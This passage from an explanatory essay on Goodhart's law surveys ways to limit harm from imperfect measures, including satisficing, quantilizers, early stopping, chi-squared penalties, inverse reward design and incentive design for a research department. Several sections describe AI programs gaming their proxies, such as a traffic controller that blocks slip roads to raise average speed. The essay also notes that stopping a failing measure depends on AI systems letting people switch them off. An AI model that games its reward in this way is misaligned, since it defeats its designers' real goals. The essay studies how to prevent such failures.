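With human goals, there may be no fact about which description is right. Charlie Steiner, who works on AI safety, argues in a series of online posts called "Reducing Goodhart" that humans have no unique set of true values. This challenges the usual picture of Goodhart's law as a gap between a measure and someone's true values. The values an observer infers from a person's behaviour depend on how the observer resolves the person's inconsistencies and extends their preferences to new situations, and different choices can lead to very different results. Steiner therefore asks how anyone could say that an AI system had got a person's values wrong without a single standard.

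One possible answer is to compare reasonable interpretations of the person. Suppose three interpretations rate plan A at 6, 6 and 5, and plan B at 10, 3 and −20. A system that adopts the first interpretation will choose B, and its measure will match that interpretation exactly. Avoiding Goodhart's law could mean avoiding plans like B, which look excellent on one reasonable interpretation and terrible on another.

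A reader of the posts objected that Steiner had shown only that the right interpretation is hard to find, not that none exists. The reader also argued that Goodhart's law does not depend on true values. If measures go wrong even in the best case, where there are true values to aim at, the problem can only be worse without them.

The first objection is fair, though the second is hasty. A measure can't be wrong about comparisons that a person's values leave open, but it can be wrong about those on which every reasonable interpretation of the values agrees. Under any reasonable interpretation of their values, for example, the officials in Hanoi did not want rat farms.

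## Setting goals with measures known to be imperfect

People often have to set a target without being able to show that it matches the goal. They can limit the damage by pursuing the measure less hard, changing it over time, making it harder to anticipate, or treating it as evidence about the goal. Which of these helps depends on why the measure and the goal are likely to diverge. For example, testing pupils more often reduces random error but doesn't stop teachers from drilling them for the test.

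The simplest way to weaken the incentive to pursue a high score is to pay less for it. Baker's formula gives the best rate of pay when a measure distorts effort. Other methods limit which high-scoring options anyone will choose.

### Settling for good enough

In 1956 the American social scientist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Satisficing helps when a measure works well at moderate scores but fails at extreme ones. For example, the planner who began with 3 units each of happiness and beauty would have gained by stopping once she had used up the spare resources.

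Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a fixed sales target. They have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than if each extra sale raised their pay. But they may still cheat to reach the target, and may stop trying once they have reached it. Some climate schemes failed partly because countries that had met their targets had no reason to cut emissions further, and could pass surplus credits to countries that had not. A limit can also become a target. After regulators capped the hours flight crews could work, airlines tried to bring every crew close to the cap, and some crews may now work more than before.

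Whoever sets a target needs some idea of where the measure stops tracking the value it stands for. The target also does not determine how people will reach it. For example, a worthless 1,000-word answer meets a 100-word minimum.

### Choosing at random among the better options

The quantilizer, designed by Jessica Taylor, deals with this second problem. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes a program that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would start from ordinary behaviour, such as the trades human traders make. It would rank these by the measure, keep the top fraction q, and pick one of them at random, with common trades more likely than rare ones.

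Let p(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour. The quantilizer chooses a with probability p(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and never otherwise, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as usual. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most

(1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a),

which is 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

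Suppose one in a million ordinary trades would cause a crash costing $1 billion, and these trades also make the most money. An ordinary trade then does $1,000 of expected damage. A program that maximises its winnings will always choose a trade that causes a crash. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose one only once in 100,000 trades, so its expected damage is $10,000 per trade, ten times that of an ordinary trade.

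Limiting expected harm in this way also lowers the score. If the scores of ordinary actions follow the standard normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.75 and the top 1% average 2.67. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds about 0.9 to the average score, but raises the limit on expected harm from 10 to 100 times the ordinary level.

The support for quantilizers is mostly mathematical, and the bound on expected harm is reassuring only to the extent that ordinary behaviour is safe. If only harmful actions score well, a quantilizer will choose a harmful action. The bound also applies to each choice separately. An agent that makes 100 choices, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. The bound holds only if an action does no more harm when a quantilizer chooses it than when a person does, which may be false if many quantilizers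 make the same trade at once.

### Stopping before the goal falls

Another approach is to pursue the measure without restriction at first but stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop, using the same geometry as the proof of the unhackability theorem, in which every policy is a point. In a finite environment, these points fill a solid with flat faces.

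An example with two features shows why the goal's value often rises and then falls. Suppose the goal is x + y, the measure is x, and the limits are 2x + y ≤ 10 with neither feature below zero. The directions in which the goal and the measure rise fastest are 45° apart. An agent that starts at x = 2, y = 2 first increases x alone, which raises the goal's value from 4 to 6 by the time it reaches the limit at x = 4, y = 2. To raise x further, it has to move along the line 2x + y = 10, losing 2 units of y for each unit of x it gains. The goal's value therefore falls from that point on, reaching 5 at x = 5, y = 0.

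Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the goal and the measure. A step at an angle α to the measure's direction could be at an angle of up to α + θ to the goal's direction, and a step at more than 90° to the goal's direction lowers the goal. The agent should therefore stop once α + θ exceeds 90°, which happens when the measure's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the example, the measure's gain per unit of distance is 1 on the first stretch and 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 along the edge. Since sin 45° ≈ 0.71, the agent stops at the corner, where the goal is worth 6.

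It would stop there even if the goal were 3x + y, which is only 18° from the measure, although following the edge would then have raised the goal's value from 14 to 15. Stopping also doesn't find the best state. When the goal is x + y, the best state is x = 0, y = 10, which has a value of 10.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids, cliffs and branching trees, with randomly generated pairs of goals and measures. Without the rule, the goal's value rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world and its size. It gave up less when the angle was small. That is a large loss when about four runs in five had no fall to prevent, so the rule suits cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain. If the designer underestimates the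 angle θ, the agent may still do as much damage as one that never stops.

### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

People usually adopt a measure because it tracks the goal in the situations they know. *Correlated Proxies* describes a simulation in which a program controls some of the cars on a motorway to shorten everyone's journeys. Its measure is average speed, which in normal traffic is a good sign of short journeys. When the program maximises average speed, its cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely but the drivers behind the blockage never get on to it.

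A designer can discourage such behaviour by subtracting a penalty for departing from a base policy, such as ordinary driving. The program then maximises

J(measure) − λ√χ²,

where J(measure) is its expected score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) compares how much time the program and the base policy spend in each situation, taking each action:

χ² = Σ (new share of time)² / (usual share of time) − 1.

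Suppose there are only two situations, and the program spends half its time in each. χ² is 1.8 if one of them usually takes up 10% of the time, and 24 if it usually takes up 1%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which chatbot developers commonly use for this purpose, rises only from 0.5 to 1.6, so it deters very unusual behaviour much less.

The penalty comes from a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between measure and goal under the base policy, and a the program's gain on the measure, in standard deviations. The gain on the goal is then at least

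(a − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

standard deviations. The term under the root limits how much of the measured gain could come from the part of the measure that is unrelated to the goal. If r = 0.8, a = 1 and χ² = 1.56, the goal must improve by at least 0.31. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the goal may have got worse. There is no guarantee at all if the program enters situations that never arise under the base policy, because the correlation contains no information about them.

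The table gives results on the true goal in five simulations. Higher results are better, and those for traffic and blood sugar are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Measure alone | Measure with χ² penalty | Training on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
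| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, pursuing the measure alone did worse than keeping the base policy, while pursuing it with the penalty did better. For traffic and blood sugar, the penalty method achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true goal. For the pandemic, where the measure left out the political damage from restrictions, it achieved only 11%.

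What the penalty compares also matters. For blood sugar, penalising only unusual doses of insulin did no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses can, over time, take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The penalty worked when it also covered the conditions the doses led to.

These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers identified by looking at the true goal. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody could do this in practice. They instead assume a correlation r and choose the policy that does best under the worst goal consistent with it. This gives a slightly sharper guarantee (0.35 instead of 0.31 in the example above), and their policies did better in the worst case than those of the earlier method. But someone still has to choose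 r, and they know of no principled way to do so. They used values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar.

A penalty of this kind discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, including new methods that would serve the goal better. It suits a task that people already do fairly well.

### Updating the measure

The theorem about omitted features applies only to fixed measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved, assuming Compactness, that an agent can reach the best feasible state if someone keeps updating the measure. According to Neth, their method calculates each feature's sensitivity, which is how much another unit of resources devoted to that feature would advance the goal. At each moment, the measure includes only the most and least sensitive features, and the agent holds the others constant.

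Suppose another hour a week would add 3 points toward a school's goal if spent on reading, 2 if spent on science and 1 if spent on art. The measure covers reading and art, so the school moves time from art to reading and gains about 2 points for the first hour. Each further hour of reading adds less, and eventually a different pair of subjects has the largest difference in the value of an extra hour. With diminishing returns in every subject, the school reaches the best timetable when an extra hour would be worth the same in all of them.

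Neth objects that this method requires measuring what people could not measure. Any feature may need to enter the measure at some point, and working out sensitivities means knowing how a change in each feature affects the goal. The agent also has to hold the remaining features constant, which is difficult if it can't observe them. This is a strong objection to the method as practical advice, but the proof shows that changing the measure can avoid a failure that occurs with every fixed incomplete measure in the model.

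Neth suggests a weaker rule, under which people construct the best measure they can, pursue it until the goal's value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know only whether that value is rising or falling. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the value may fall from the start, but it limits the damage.

Even that much can be hard to know, because harm may appear years later and the value may fall for reasons unrelated to the measure. At Fort Benning, Holtfreter's tracking data would have shown that officials should stop paying for tails, but not how much of the increase in pigs was due to rain and how much to the bait. Neth thinks the rule is plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions can keep a failing target in place. For AI systems, the rule also depends on the systems allowing people to switch them off.

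### Several measures

If a school judges teachers only on reading and arithmetic, science, art and sport don't count. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of the missing subjects, such as hours of art lessons, weakens the pressure to drop them. With several measures, exploiting one can also lower the score on another. A committee that can't agree on one goal may still agree on a mixture of goals.

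Adding measures is less useful when they share a flaw. Testing more subjects takes up more lesson time and doesn't help if pupils cheat in every subject. Liu and colleagues found that combining several reward models to judge a chatbot's answers improved the answers only slightly. With each new measure, the regulator also has another loophole to look for and the agent has another thing to keep track of.

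### Secrecy, chance and choosing afterwards

When people exploit a measure deliberately, the regulator can make it harder to anticipate. Exams work this way, because pupils know the subject but not the questions. Manheim notes that secrecy works only if people understand the goal, since otherwise they don't know what to work towards. Secrecy also becomes less effective as people see who is rewarded. A secret measure therefore works best if the regulator uses it once and replaces it, as examiners do with their questions.

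Choosing a measure at random makes gaming it less profitable, even when everyone knows the possible measures. Suppose a teacher will make an extra effort only if it earns her more than 3 bonus points. She could use that effort on a trick that adds 10 points to one of five measures, or on better teaching, which adds 4 points to each. If she knows that her bonus depends only on the measure the trick raises, the trick earns her more. If the school instead draws one of the five measures by lot at the end of the year, the trick earns an average of 2 points, too few to justify the effort, while better teaching still earns 4. But a trick that raised all five measures would be as profitable as before, and teachers who did equally good work could receive different bonuses by luck.

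A regulator can also choose the measure after seeing what people did. This lets it ignore results that someone has obviously manipulated, but also lets it justify a decision it has already made. Manheim suggests publishing a list of measures in advance and appointing an uninvolved third party whose only power is to drop some of them or change their weights. People then have less reason to manipulate a measure, because it may not count if they do. Randomisation and later choice can both seem unfair, and choosing later also delays the feedback people need to improve.

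Manheim supports these suggestions with examples and judgement, not with experiments that compare them, so they are most convincing as a list of trade-offs for a regulator to consider.

In his commentary on John and colleagues' article, the evolutionary biologist David Haig goes further, suggesting that people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how others will judge their work. He points out that Monet and Picasso did not paint by numbers. In markets and natural selection, too, some competitors succeed and others fail without anyone announcing the criteria beforehand. His argument is strongest for creative work, where even an expert may not know what to look for until she sees it.

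Haig recognises that clear criteria give agents more opportunities to manipulate the result but give regulators fewer opportunities for favouritism. He has seen both problems as a university teacher. Weaker students want detailed marking schemes that limit his discretion, while administrators judge teachers by student ratings, which depend partly on the marks the teachers give. So teachers and students can reward each other, and marks lose their meaning. Unpredictable judgement therefore makes most sense where agents are more likely to game the criteria than judges are to abuse their discretion. Markets are also a doubtful model of fairness, because a company that fails in one can't demand an explanation.

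Manheim's last resort is to keep measuring performance but stop tying rewards to the results. A company could use performance figures to identify who is doing well and who is struggling, and ask the first group to mentor the second. This removes much of the incentive to manipulate the figures, but the incentive can return if someone later attaches rewards to them. A similar change happened in England, where a short phonics test designed to find young children at risk of reading problems soon became a way of grading schools and teachers.

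### Treating the measure as evidence

Under all these designs, the agent still pursues a higher score, within limits. An agent can instead use the measure as evidence about the goal, as the Bayesian correction does for noisy scores. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers how much an agent can learn just from knowing that maximising measures tends to go wrong.

Let V be a plan's score and W the unknown error, so that the plan's true value is U = V + W. If the agent thinks positive and negative errors are equally likely, they cancel out on average, and it will just maximise V. But people who invoke Goodhart's law usually believe that the highest-scoring plan is worse than some default, such as carrying on as before. If they are right, W must be lower for the highest-scoring plan than for the default, by more than the difference in their scores.

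Suppose the default plan scores 10 without error, while the highest-scoring plan scores 100 with an error of either +200 or −200. The agent first expects the second plan to be worth 100. Once it learns that this plan is worse than the default, only the error of −200 is possible, so the plan is worth −100. This restriction on the error becomes stronger as agents become more powerful, because the highest available score rises and a larger error is needed to make the plan worse than the default.

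One reader replied that the agent will look for another plan. If a slightly different plan scores 95 and its error is unrelated to the first plan's, the agent will still expect it to be worth 95 and choose it. To prevent this, the agent would have to believe that every plan with a suspiciously high score is worse than the default, which the reader suspected might be a complicated way of describing a satisficer. The objection is correct when the errors are unrelated, so knowing Goodhart's law helps only if the agent also knows which plans are likely to fail together. Armstrong accepts that the agent needs other information to find a good plan.

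In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) add important information about the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths instead of grass where possible. Her reward function works well for grass and dirt, but the robot later comes across lava, which she never considered.

The method assumes that designers tend to write measures that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Let w be the true goal and m a possible measure. The probability that the designer writes m is proportional to

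exp(β × the average value, by w, of the behaviour that m produces in those situations),

where β expresses how skilled the designer is. With β = 1, she is about 20 times as likely to write one measure as another whose behaviour is worth 3 points less to her, since e³ ≈ 20. The robot uses this model in reverse to infer which goals could have led her to write the measure it received.

Alice would have written the same measure whether she considers lava harmless or worth −100, because there was no lava in the situations she imagined. The measure is therefore no evidence either way. If the robot began by thinking the two equally likely, it still does. Crossing the lava might save it 2 points of time, but the expected value is

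2 − 0.5 × 100 = −48,

so it goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the robot averse to risk, so that it avoids states whose value is very uncertain.

In their simulations, this robot did substantially better than one that took the measure literally. It avoided lava even when the designer had given it no category for lava. In another test, some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that registered as the target on both sensors.

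This method addresses omissions that show up only in new situations. It can't correct a measure that was already wrong in the situations the designer considered, because it assumes her measure worked fairly well there. The robot must also know what those situations were, and the true goal must be among the goals it considers possible. The method supplies the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too. The method also makes the robot too cautious, because a robot that treats everything new like lava will also go around harmless gravel.

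### A research department sets its targets

Suppose a research department wants to produce significant work. It starts paying a bonus for each paper, and the number of papers rises from 60 to 90 a year. Outside experts read 30 papers from before the change and 30 from after, and they consider 15 of the earlier papers significant but only 9 of the later ones. If these shares hold for all the papers, the department now produces 27 significant papers a year, down from 30.

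The gap could be due to chance. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison in seven. If the panel read all 150 papers and found the same shares, the probability would fall to about one in fifty. The gap could also be due to an outside event, such as the loss of a large grant. The department can check this by looking at similar departments that did not introduce a bonus. If they declined as well, abolishing the bonus may change little.

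If neither explains the fall, the department can find out where the extra papers came from, since different causes call for different remedies.

- Researchers may be dividing one study into several papers. The count then exaggerates how much work they do, and the department can count studies instead, or ask each person to submit only their best papers.
- They may be neglecting work that the count leaves out. Manheim notes that pressure to publish in leading journals gives researchers a reason to keep their data private for future papers instead of sharing it. The department then needs a weaker bonus and some measure of the neglected work.
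- They may be trading favours, for example by adding one another's names to papers. More measures will not help if the same people can manipulate them all, but unpredictable checks might.

Suppose the panel finds that 20 of the 30 extra papers come from divided studies, and that researchers wrote most of the others in a hurry. The main causes would then be that the count is easy to inflate and leaves out significance. The department could abolish the bonus and require only one paper a year, a target low enough that nobody has to divide a study to reach it. Every three years, each researcher would submit two papers to outside readers, who would judge their significance and originality. The department would publish these criteria in advance but choose the readers after the papers came in, so that nobody could write to please them. The readers would explain their judgments in writing, and researchers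 could appeal.

With two readers per paper and half a day for each reading, this would take about 13 working days a year. It would also bring back some of the favouritism that counting papers was supposed to prevent, so the reasons and appeals matter.

Several of the other designs suit this department badly. A quantilizer or a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would favour research that resembles existing research, but the department wants originality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updated measure would require the department to know how much another hour spent on each aspect of research is worth. Neth's rule is more practical. To apply it, a separate panel could read a random sample of all the department's papers every three years, with no effect on anyone's pay or promotion. If fewer were significant than before, and similar departments had not also declined, the department would suspend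 the scheme and look for the cause again.
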